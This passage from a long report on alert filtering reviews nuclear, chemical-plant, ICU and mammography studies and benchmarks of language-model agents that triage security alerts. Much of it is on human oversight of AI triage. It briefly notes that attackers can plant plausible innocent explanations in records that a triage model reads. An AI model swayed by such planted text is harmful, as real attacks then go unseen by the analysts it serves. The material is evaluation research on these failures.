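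Shared mistakes therefore make the filter less harmful here, but they also make it look better than it is. An analyst who catches 60 of the remaining 95 attacks has a detection rate of 63 per cent, up from 60 per cent, without having improved. Shared mistakes also make the analyst a poor check on the filter, because an analyst who reviews a sample of closed alerts may dismiss the same attacks that the filter did.

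*Agentic Security* (2026) makes a related point about running two automated stages in series. If 5 per cent of findings are real, a first stage that passes 90 per cent of real findings and 30 per cent of false ones produces output that is 14 per cent real. Adding an independent second stage that passes 85 per cent of real findings and 10 per cent of false ones raises that share to 57 per cent. It also lowers total detection from 90 to 76.5 per cent, which is easy to overlook when the queue is shorter. If the second stage is just another prompt to the same model, the two stages are effectively one detector, and the expected reduction in false alarms may not appear.

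The prevalence of real alerts also changes. Suppose an attack campaign raises their number from 10 to 100 a day. The filter now closes five real alerts a day instead of one every two days, but the queue grows by only 17 per cent. The clearest sign of the change is that real alerts now make up about 16 per cent of the queue. A team that suddenly finds many more attacks should loosen the cut-off so that the filter closes fewer alerts, even though its analysts are already busy.

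People may be slow to adapt too. In the research that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually changed their cut-off less than the odds and the consequences of errors warranted. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a study by Dutt and colleagues in which participants judged simulated security alarms, 32 per cent of them real. Those who had trained on a stream with 52 per cent real alarms caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than those who had trained on one with 12 per cent. Analysts who learned their job on an unfiltered stream may therefore need retraining after a filter is introduced.

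The closing rule also needs accurate probabilities. Aljumaily and colleagues applied a standard correction to their model's probabilities at three simulated sites. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies shrank from 3.6 to 2.1 percentage points at one site but grew at the other two, from 3.2 to 6.4 and from 2.9 to 4.2. A cut-off of 1 in 3,000 is about 0.03%, so even the smallest gap is more than 60 times larger. Errors may be smaller for probabilities near zero, but a team would have to check thousands of labelled alerts to find out.

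A cut-off that works at one site may also fail at another. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved their system unchanged to a new simulated site with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, it raised 0.55 false alarms a day, 11 times the target. Refitting its model of normal operation on 60 recordings from the new site cut the rate to 0.036 a day.

Chowdhury and Tanvir found in a simulation that poorly calibrated confidence scores led to many more missed attacks. But the two versions they compared also had different cut-offs. The version with uncorrected scores escalated an alert only at 0.7 or more, while the version with corrected scores used a cut-off of about 0.09. The lower cut-off alone could account for much of the improvement. No analysts took part, so the simulation also cannot show how people would respond to the extra alerts.

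## Does hiding or reordering alerts help the people in charge?

Designers of alarm software typically aim to cut the number of alarms by about half. Whether this helps depends on how well operators handle the remaining alarms. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the research, it could not tell whether fewer alarms made operators perform better, so it ran its own trial.

### Six crews in a simulator

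Twelve volunteer operators from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland worked in pairs at a full simulator in Halden, Norway. They had about ten years of control-room experience on average. Each pair went through 16 disturbances lasting 30 to 45 minutes. Eight were fairly simple, such as a turbine trip, and eight were complex, such as oil getting into the compressed-air system.

The crews used eight versions of the alarm system. Some versions showed every alarm. Others picked out either nuisance alarms (about half the total) or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three-quarters). The software either hid these alarms in a list that operators could call up, or moved them to a separate low-priority screen and silenced them. Each crew used every version twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for a total of 96 trials.

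To measure performance, the researchers compared readings such as pressures and water levels with those from an ideal response. An expert checked the crew's observations and actions against a list prepared in advance to produce a task score out of 100. The researchers also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what the plant was doing.

Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and the plant readings did not differ significantly between versions. These are the average task scores for a display that combined fixed alarm tiles with lists:

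| Alarms removed from the main display | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 80.5 | 78.3 |
| About half | 72.5 | 63.5 | 68.0 |
| About three-quarters | 81.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 |

The crews did worst with half the alarms removed, and about as well with all the alarms as with a quarter of them, so the scores don't show that removing alarms helped. The Commission called this result puzzling. It may be a fluke, because hiding half the alarms made no difference on another display, where every alarm had its own tile (78.8 with all the alarms and 78.7 with half). The researchers also ran many statistical tests, accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten, and warned that some of their significant results would be spurious.

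### What can a null result from six crews rule out?

On the tile display, scores with and without hidden alarms differed by only 0.1 points. This is weak evidence that hiding alarms has no effect, because scores varied widely between trials. Treating the trials as independent gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 points worse to 19 points better. Crews using the tile display scored about 18 points lower in complex scenarios than in simple ones, so hiding half the alarms could have mattered as much as the difficulty of the disturbance without the trial detecting it. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 50 crews.

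Part of the variation came from the scenarios. Different crews used the same version of the alarm system during different disturbances, and the disturbances within each group of eight varied in difficulty. The Commission tried to balance this through the order of the trials but concluded that two levels of complexity were too crude.

The study provides even less evidence about rare failures. In 24 trials using the largest alarm reduction, the crews missed no disturbances. With so few trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, and a plant owner would want to know whether it was closer to one in a thousand.

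The trial tested the benefit of a shorter alarm list when the filter was right, but not the most important risk, which is the harm when the filter hides an alarm that matters. A larger version of the same trial would have the same gap, because the software apparently never hid such an alarm. The operators identified no important information among the alarms it had picked out as low priority in any of the 16 scenarios. That is encouraging for these particular rules, although operators who rarely read the low-priority list were not ideal judges of it.

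The Commission decided that a flaw in the trial was unlikely to have hidden a real benefit. It thought the alarm system made little difference because the operators had many other sources of information. They could follow trend graphs and diagrams of the plant, and one operator said he stopped using the alarms once he had recognised the disturbance. When the message list filled up, many operators switched to the tiles. None of the versions was deliberately bad, and even the unfiltered one used colour to mark important alarms.

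This explanation is plausible, and the Commission suggested two ways to test it. Researchers could repeat part of the trial in an older control room with fewer displays, or compare crews who have no alarm system with crews who have only an alarm system. If the explanation is right, filtering should make more difference to people who depend on alerts for most of their information.

### What operators preferred and what they knew

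The operators' opinions were much clearer than the scores. Ten of the 12 ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked the unfiltered system last. Ten also preferred being able to call up hidden alarms over having a permanent low-priority screen, which they thought might distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list.

Their support was conditional. One operator wanted the largest reduction in alarms only if the logic was completely correct. Others wanted to keep access to the hidden alarms to confirm events after a reactor trip. They also did not want operators to change the filtering level during a shift, because a colleague who did not know about the change could misread a screen showing few alarms.

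Several operators said they noticed the filtering's effect mainly after a disturbance was over. A preference formed then may reflect how pleasant the system is to use more than how much it helps during an emergency.

The questions that the researchers asked during the pauses gave a less favourable picture of hidden alarms. These are the average scores for awareness of the plant's condition on the combined display, where a higher score is better:

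| Treatment of less important alarms | Early in the scenario | Late in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with all the others | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| On a separate low-priority screen | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Hidden, but available on request | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Operators with hidden alarms knew more at the start, when a short list makes the first few alarms easy to read, but later they knew less than operators who had the low-priority screen. That screen may have helped operators follow the disturbance as it developed, even if they only glanced at it. Later scores with hidden alarms were no worse than those with no filtering, so hiding alarms seems to have stopped helping rather than done harm.

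The Commission tested the difference between the two filtered arrangements and found that it was unlikely to be due to chance. It also pointed out that the crews' other results did not suffer, so they probably still knew what was critical. With three-quarters of the alarms removed from the main display, operators rated their workload slightly higher when those alarms were hidden (41 out of 100) than when they were on the extra screen (37), possibly because they had to look for the hidden ones.

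### Does filtering help people notice a second fault?

A single familiar disturbance may be too easy a test, because an experienced crew can recognise a turbine trip from its first few alarms, whatever else is on the screen. A second, unrelated fault is harder to notice while the first is still setting off alarms. The Commission's review of earlier research includes three studies of this problem, and their results conflict.

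In 1985, Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews in 12 simulated scenarios. Their filter removed about half the alarms, and the crews could not retrieve them. Crews detected 81 per cent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of those that came late, when many alarms were already active. Filtering had little effect on this drop. But the researchers had changed the display as well as the filtering, so a poor display could have cancelled out a benefit from filtering.

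In Fujita's experiments in the late 1980s, nine crews of three used a Japanese system that coloured alarms red if the operator had to act, yellow for cautions and green for status information. The crews identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary alarm system, but they found the second fault faster in three of four scenarios. They also took control action sooner in two of the four. Fujita concluded that the colours made operators less fixated on the first fault.

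The Commission suggested that differences in the scenarios, the filtering logic or the rest of the control room might explain the conflict. Another difference is that Baker's filter deleted minor alarms, while Fujita's system left them visible in a less urgent colour. The two teams also measured different things, and a crew can find a fault sooner without finding more faults overall.

Fink and colleagues (1992) tested 15 licensed operators on a simulator that reproduced only the alarm system. One version suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip, making the unusual ones easier to see. With this version, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as with a conventional tile display. It also used a screen in place of tiles, so suppression may not account for all of the improvement. One operator objected to this version because the timing of the normal alarms helps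 a crew understand what is happening.

The suppression in Fink's study targeted alarms that engineers expect a trip to cause, so anything unexpected stayed on display. After a general 50 per cent cut, however, the remaining alarms may be just as routine as the hidden ones.

The effect of filtering may also depend on what other information participants have. Fink's operators had only the alarms to work from. In a 1982 study by Marshall, filtering helped inexperienced students diagnose some faults more accurately from still pictures of alarm lists. Professionals in full simulators gained less. Three operators in a 1988 study by Fujita and Sanquist liked their filter but performed no better with it. A security analyst who learns about attacks mainly from a queue is probably closer to Fink's operators than to the Loviisa crews, although none of these studies tested security analysts.

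### Marking the important alarms

Fujita's result suggests that people may benefit from knowing which alarms matter even if the system hides nothing. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Their 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes how the researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

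| Group | Alarms | Help with the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Procedures on paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Procedures on paper |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | Procedures on screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | Procedures on screen and AI suggestions |

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, report how helpful participants found the system. Each participant dealt with three faults, such as a failed pressure controller on the methanol tank. In the first scenario, group 1 gave an average rating of 2.8 for help in telling the alarms' priorities apart, while group 2 gave 4.4. This gap is to be expected because group 1 had no priority colours to rate. Both groups gave the alarm list itself an average rating of 4.3.

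The participants' behaviour is better evidence. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that group 1 reacted and responded more slowly than the others, opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical, and went back to the right one only after failing to fix the problem.

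Colours did not solve every problem. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others alone, but none managed to. This is an argument for hiding minor alarms during an emergency, because people find it hard to ignore an alarm they can see. Participants could also have been reacting sensibly to doubts about whether the supervisor was right.

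### Telling people how likely a fault is

A priority colour usually reflects how serious a problem would be, while a likelihood alarm shows how probable it is. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) tested likelihood alarms on 60 students. The students controlled a simulated water-heating process on one screen while a second screen to the side showed alarms for two possible nuclear faults.

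In the ordinary version, the message "Alarm" was right half the time. The likelihood version split these messages into "Alarm", which was right nine times in ten, and "Warning", which was right one time in ten. Students could ignore a message, or acknowledge it and check the plant's indicators before deciding whether the fault was real.

The researchers scored how well students separated real faults from false ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

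| Task | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which messages about the first fault to act on | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the first fault | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosing the second fault | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The result in the top row is less impressive than it looks. With the ordinary alarm, every message looked the same and had an even chance of being false, so nobody could have done much better than guess. The improvement in diagnosis is more impressive because students in both groups could check the indicators. It was greatest when the first fault made the indicators for the second one misleading. In those cases, the label gave students a separate clue about whether the second fault was real.

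Students tended to ignore the "Warning" messages, so the less urgent label had much the same effect as suppression, even though the system hid nothing. Each student received 40 messages about each fault, and 20 of them were real. At the stated rates, 18 of the 20 "Alarm" messages and two of the 20 "Warning" messages would have been real. Someone who ignored every warning would therefore halve the number of checks and miss a tenth of the faults.

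Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault would be. One of the two simulated faults was a ruptured steam generator tube, which takes moments to check for and could be very serious to miss. Designers should use a "Warning" level only for problems that can safely wait, because people are likely to skip it.

Ignoring one message could also make another harder to judge. Ragsdale and colleagues found that students who had a likelihood alarm for the first fault and an ordinary alarm for the second often did not check the first fault. They then had more trouble with the second because they did not know whether the first was distorting the second's indicators. So a low-probability alert can be worth reading because it helps people interpret other alerts.

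The experiment used students, and its faults were real half the time. Actual nuclear faults of this kind are extremely rare, so even a good likelihood alarm would be unlikely to be right nine times in ten.

### When software adds advice

The fourth group in Turin also had an AI system that suggested what to do. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the system could identify the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded and give a short version of the procedure. Unlike a filter, which removes information, this kind of support adds to what the operator sees.

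Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues found in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that this kind of support can improve performance and reduce mental workload. But operators' awareness of the situation tended to decrease, which the researchers attributed to complacency from relying too much on the system. Such operators may perform well until the system's advice is wrong, then have trouble taking over.

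In the experiment's fourth group, many participants preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read a full procedure, and several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues blamed this partly on the AI repeating information already on the screen.

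These participants could reject the advice because they could still see the alarms and the procedures. If the same software had closed alarms automatically, they would not have seen any conflict, even when the software was wrong.

### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening provides a much larger test, with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the comparison group, while in the other group an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

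Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44 per cent reduction in reading workload. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from how the AI allocated readers.

In this trial, one radiologist still read each mammogram that the AI scored low, but a second did not. Suppose the AI gives a low score to 100 mammograms that do show cancer, and a radiologist reading alone would recognise 70 of them. The Swedish arrangement then misses 30 cancers, while a system that closed every low-scoring case would miss all 100. The 70 cancers that the radiologist finds also show the hospital where the AI was wrong, feedback it would not get from its everyday work if low-scoring cases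 were closed automatically.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, which include those that the screening missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of these, although chance could explain a difference of that size. Without this follow-up, the researchers could not have told whether the lighter workload led to more missed cancers.

Keeping a human reader for every case limits how much work can be saved. If two people normally read each image and one always remains, the reading workload can fall by at most half, so a 44 per cent reduction is already close to the maximum. A security team with 10,000 alerts a day and time to read 500 needs a 95 per cent reduction, so it cannot copy the Swedish arrangement. The trial's good results do not show that closing the other 9,500 alerts unread would be safe.

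## How often do AI triage systems dismiss alerts that matter?

Whether a team can safely leave 9,500 alerts a day unread depends on how many of them are real. Published miss rates for AI triage range from about 1 per cent to 70 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers ran their tests, so two published rates may not measure the same thing.

### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

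Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, from recordings that the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) made of a test network under attack. They replayed four days of activity through Wazuh, a security-monitoring product, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Attacks caused 225 of them, or 18 per cent. After investigating an alert, an agent must escalate it to an analyst or dismiss it.

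They tried five common ways of organising a language model's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, with each result guiding the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
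| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, although Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text. Taking a majority vote of three investigations was unlikely to help. If each investigation independently has a slightly less than 50% chance of detecting an attack, the chance that at least two detect it is slightly lower than the chance that any given one does.

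The five approaches often missed different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Its analysts would have received 342 alerts, 143 of them harmless.

### Three ways to close an alert too early

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 99 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30 per cent when it found at least one record around the alert. But an empty result only rules out what the agent searched for, so an agent that searches the wrong hour can miss evidence of an attack.

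Dismissing an alert when an investigation finds no records is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. The wrong ones made up about a third of all missed attack alerts. The lack of records may not have caused all of these misses, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognise anyway. Searching more did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9 per cent after two empty results.

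Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Self-Refine's mistakes were mostly escalations of harmless alerts, whereas Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new records, only reinterpreting the evidence it already had.

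The agents also investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. An analyst can correct a wrong escalation, but a dismissal may be final, so it ought to require more evidence. Each of the five approaches made roughly as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, and four of them found fewer records before a dismissal.

### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. A Strategist agent chooses the searches and gives a verdict, citing its evidence. An Adversary agent sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge agent then decides the case or orders another round of searches. The Judge may escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack, and may dismiss it only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation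 or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

In one case, the Strategist suggested that seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that every login came from the same internal address and none had failed, which is what happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent. It sent analysts 18.4 per cent of all alerts, and only 12 of those were harmless. On average, it made 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents to process.

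The Challenger and Judge do not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false escalation. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. The full system cut false escalations from five to one but processed more than five times as much text.

The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. The developers told it to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and not to take a lack of supporting records as a sign that an alert is harmless. They also told it that, for scanning attacks, the alert's own contents may be the only evidence. A team could try similar instructions with a single agent before using three.

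### Two rules that would have beaten AIDA

In the benchmark's breakdown by detection rule, two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8 per cent of the attack alerts, compared with AIDA's 96.9 per cent, with no false escalations.

The comparison shows how narrow the test was, but it does not show that the agents are useless, because nobody could have chosen those two rules without first seeing the answers. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder's software requesting web pages that did not exist, either to find hidden directories or to look for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. On another network, broken links might produce the same errors all day, and an agent that escalated every web error would send analysts too many false alarms. The test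 could not reveal this problem because the sample has no harmless web errors from those two rules.

Only five attack alerts came from other rules, and the counts suggest that AIDA missed four of them: all three about an intruder scanning for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator powers. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but the overall figure of 3.1 per cent does not show how AIDA handles attacks that have moved beyond scanning websites.

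Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second AIT recording, whose attacks included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be from about 1 to 24 per cent. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted that as enough to dismiss it.

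The result also depends on the language model. AIDA caught the same number of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1, but it caught only 5 of 54 with Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models might also improve the five standard approaches, which ran only on GPT-4.1.

Simple methods have done well on other alerts from the same AIT project. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT, the Sophos system that learns from analysts' decisions, with a rule that scored each alert by how often its category had recently been malicious. Both removed 95 per cent of the alerts. AACT missed 9.0 per cent of the malicious ones and the rule missed 12.4 per cent.

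In *CT0* (2026), a learned model was much worse than a simple alert count at choosing which alerts to review. The researchers grouped 1.6 million AIT alerts by machine, type and five-minute period, and let each method pick about a quarter of the groups. Ranking groups by their number of alerts picked 42.4 per cent of the groups that contained attacks, the learned model picked 6.0 per cent, and random selection would have picked about 25 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask how a product compares with a simple rule on the same alerts.

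### Counting attacks instead of alerts

An attack often sets off several alerts, so closing one of them may do no harm. Direct-Prompt missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH but escalated 133 alerts about the two kinds of web scan, so analysts would have learned of both kinds.

In Canale's test, detection software on a simulated network found 39 attacks over a day and a half and passed its alerts to one of two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4. The models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives they received. They also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, which left analysts with no alert about 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks, or 31 to 44 per cent.

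Canale then added a fixed policy to limit which alerts Gemini 4 could close. The policy sends rare, severe signals and alerts with high accumulated risk straight to analysts, and lets the model close others only when its stated confidence is high. Detection also improved because this version combined evidence across linked accounts and machines.

| | First three simulated worlds | Three fresh worlds |
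|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks whose fate depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks the model erased | 0 | 4 |

In the first three worlds, the model also cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It erased none of the 25 attacks there, but this was partly luck, since a model that erases one attack in ten would still erase none of 25 about 7 per cent of the time. Over all six worlds, the model erased 4 of the 48 attacks left to it, or 8 per cent. That was less than 2 per cent of the 255 attacks the system detected, because the policy kept most of them away from the model.

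In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that reached an analyst. A network with fewer data sources may not produce these overlapping alerts. When Canale tried the detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the staged intrusions only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day.

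The largest losses occurred before the model received any alerts. In the first three worlds, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 (17 per cent) of unfamiliar types. Tests that start from existing alerts, such as ALERT-BENCH, cannot measure this loss.

Attackers can make any of these miss rates worse by planting plausible innocent explanations in the records that the model reads.

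### Why other tests report fewer misses

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested a security agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services. They used a language model to create variations on 129 patterns from past incidents, had security engineers review them, and staged the resulting 794 cases in real cloud accounts. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and rejected 73.4 per cent of the false alarms, although the paper's figures for individual types of attack imply a rejection rate closer to 69 per cent.

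The difference between these results and AIDA's becomes clearer when real attacks are rare. Attacks made up 60 per cent of the SIR-Bench cases, so the 85 wrongly escalated false alarms looked few beside the 461 correctly identified attacks. If each system kept its error rates in a stream of 10,000 alerts with ten real ones, both would pass nearly all ten, but AIDA would also pass about 120 false alerts and Amazon's agent about 2,700. A team with time to review 500 alerts could not use the agent at that setting.

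Begimher and colleagues also say that experienced analysts typically find 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. These figures come from everyday operations under time pressure. No analysts reviewed the 794 cases, so the test does not show that the agent is better than people.

The main tests differ in several ways at once:

| System | Real share of the alerts | Missed | What counts as a miss | Source of the labels | Data |
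|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 18% | 3.1% | A dismissed alert | Records of the staged attack | Recorded test network |
| Canale's model without the policy | 57% | 31–44% | An attack with no alert left | The simulator | Simulation |
| Amazon's agent | 60% | 2.9% | A dismissed case | Staged events, checked by engineers | Staged attacks in cloud accounts |
| AACT | About 13% | 1.36% | A closed alert | The company's analysts | Live customers |

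The most realistic data come from AACT, which closed 61 per cent of about 3.1 million alerts from customers' networks over six months. Turcotte and colleagues estimated a miss rate of 1.36 per cent, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, from a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but that analysts still review.

AACT's low rate of wrongly closed alerts could still amount to some 5,700 alerts in six months. This is the figure if the rate is a share of the alerts that deserved investigation, as in the company's offline tests, and if about 13 per cent of the 3.1 million alerts did. Apart from the two incidents that Sophos traced to mislabelled alerts, the incidents behind the wrongly closed alerts had set off further alerts, so AACT did not miss them entirely.

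The miss rate depends on the cut-off as well as the data. In offline tests, AACT missed about 22 per cent of the alerts that deserved investigation at a cut-off of 0.5. With a more cautious cut-off it missed 1.5 per cent, but removed only 34 per cent of the alerts from the queue. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts are left for analysts to review.

AACT's labels are also less reliable than those of a staged attack because they are analysts' decisions. Suppose 100 alerts come from real attacks and analysts would recognise 88 of them. They would dismiss the other 12, so closing those would count as correct. If AACT closes one of the 88, its measured miss rate is about 1 per cent, even though 13 of the 100 alerts go unrecognised. Staged attacks avoid this problem, but the harmless activity around them may be tidier than on a real network.

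Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for a security company, tested CORTEX, the group of agents that divides an investigation into stages, on several thousand investigations from working security centres, again using analysts' verdicts as labels. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single agent with the same tools, but give no separate miss rate. They say they calculated the false-positive rate on "non-actionable predictions" that were wrong. Taken literally, that would be the share of dismissals that were mistakes, which is almost the opposite of a false-positive rate. A buyer would need the raw counts to know which rate they measured.

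Some tests are too small to show much about how often an agent misses attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect score for an agent on six invented alerts, four of which called for escalation. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested their own agent on only eight real tickets from a university security centre, and measured time rather than missed attacks. They handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent. The agent cut the total time by 56 per cent on tickets they had already handled by hand, but by only 4 per cent on tickets where they used the agent first. Much of the apparent saving may therefore have come from already knowing the ticket.

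### An older contest in intensive care

Hospital researchers faced the same trade-off a decade earlier. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* cites a study in which 88.8 per cent of the heart-rhythm alarms that experts checked were false. In 2015, the medical-data archive PhysioNet and the conference Computing in Cardiology ran a contest to suppress false alarms for five dangerous conditions, including asystole, in which the heart stops beating.

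Entrants received 750 recordings to develop their methods, and the organisers kept another 500 hidden for the final test. The recordings came from patients in four hospitals, and experts had judged whether each alarm was true. The scoring counted a suppressed true alarm as five errors and a false alarm left sounding as one, which is a low penalty for missing a patient whose heart may have stopped. Under this scoring, a program does best if it suppresses any alarm whose chance of being true is below about one in six.

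According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winning programs suppressed 88 per cent of the false alarms and 8 per cent of the true ones. With another 30 seconds of recording, they suppressed 80 per cent of the false alarms and only 1 per cent of the true ones. If 888 of every 1,000 alarms are false, the extra time lets about eight more true alarms and 71 more false ones sound. But it also delays every alarm by half a minute, which matters a great deal in asystole.

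Researchers kept using the recordings after the contest. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review from 2022, found 20 publications from the contest and eight others with the same aim. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, also from 2022, applied contrastive learning, a newer technique, to the contest's recordings. The technique generally teaches a model to represent similar examples alike and different ones differently. A shared set of recordings makes methods easier to compare, but after years of working with the same recordings, researchers may be choosing methods that suit them.

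An average miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one type of alarm. An earlier program by Aboukhalil and colleagues suppressed 59.7 per cent of false alarms. It also suppressed 9.4 per cent of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but none of the true alarms for the other conditions. A hospital could have used the program only for the other conditions and let every ventricular tachycardia alarm sound.

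## How does filtering change the attention of the person supervising it?

Without a filter on a tank's high-level alarm, silence means that the level is normal or that the sensor has failed. With a filter, silence can also mean that the filter hid the alarm. Suppose a plant runs for 10,000 hours and has a real problem in 100 of them. If the sensors miss the problem in two of those hours and the filter hides the alarm in ten of the other 98, twelve problem hours pass in silence instead of two, and the operator can't tell from anything in the control room which of the quiet hours they were.

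### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alerting system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when none does. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are real, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. People have less reason to act on the alarm of a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but if it has never missed a fire, they can still trust its silence.

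Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

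Students whose alarm missed failures relied on it less. They watched the gauge more closely and tracked the ball less well, but when the alarm did sound they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms reduced reliance and also slowed responses. Students who received them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than students who had no alarm. They also tracked the ball badly while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge.

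Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had already found signs of this in eye movements. Pilots who received many false alarms looked more at the raw instruments. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found the same asymmetry in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, where false alarms also affected reliance but misses did not affect compliance. In some experiments, misses also reduced compliance slightly, which further weakens the separation between reliance and compliance.

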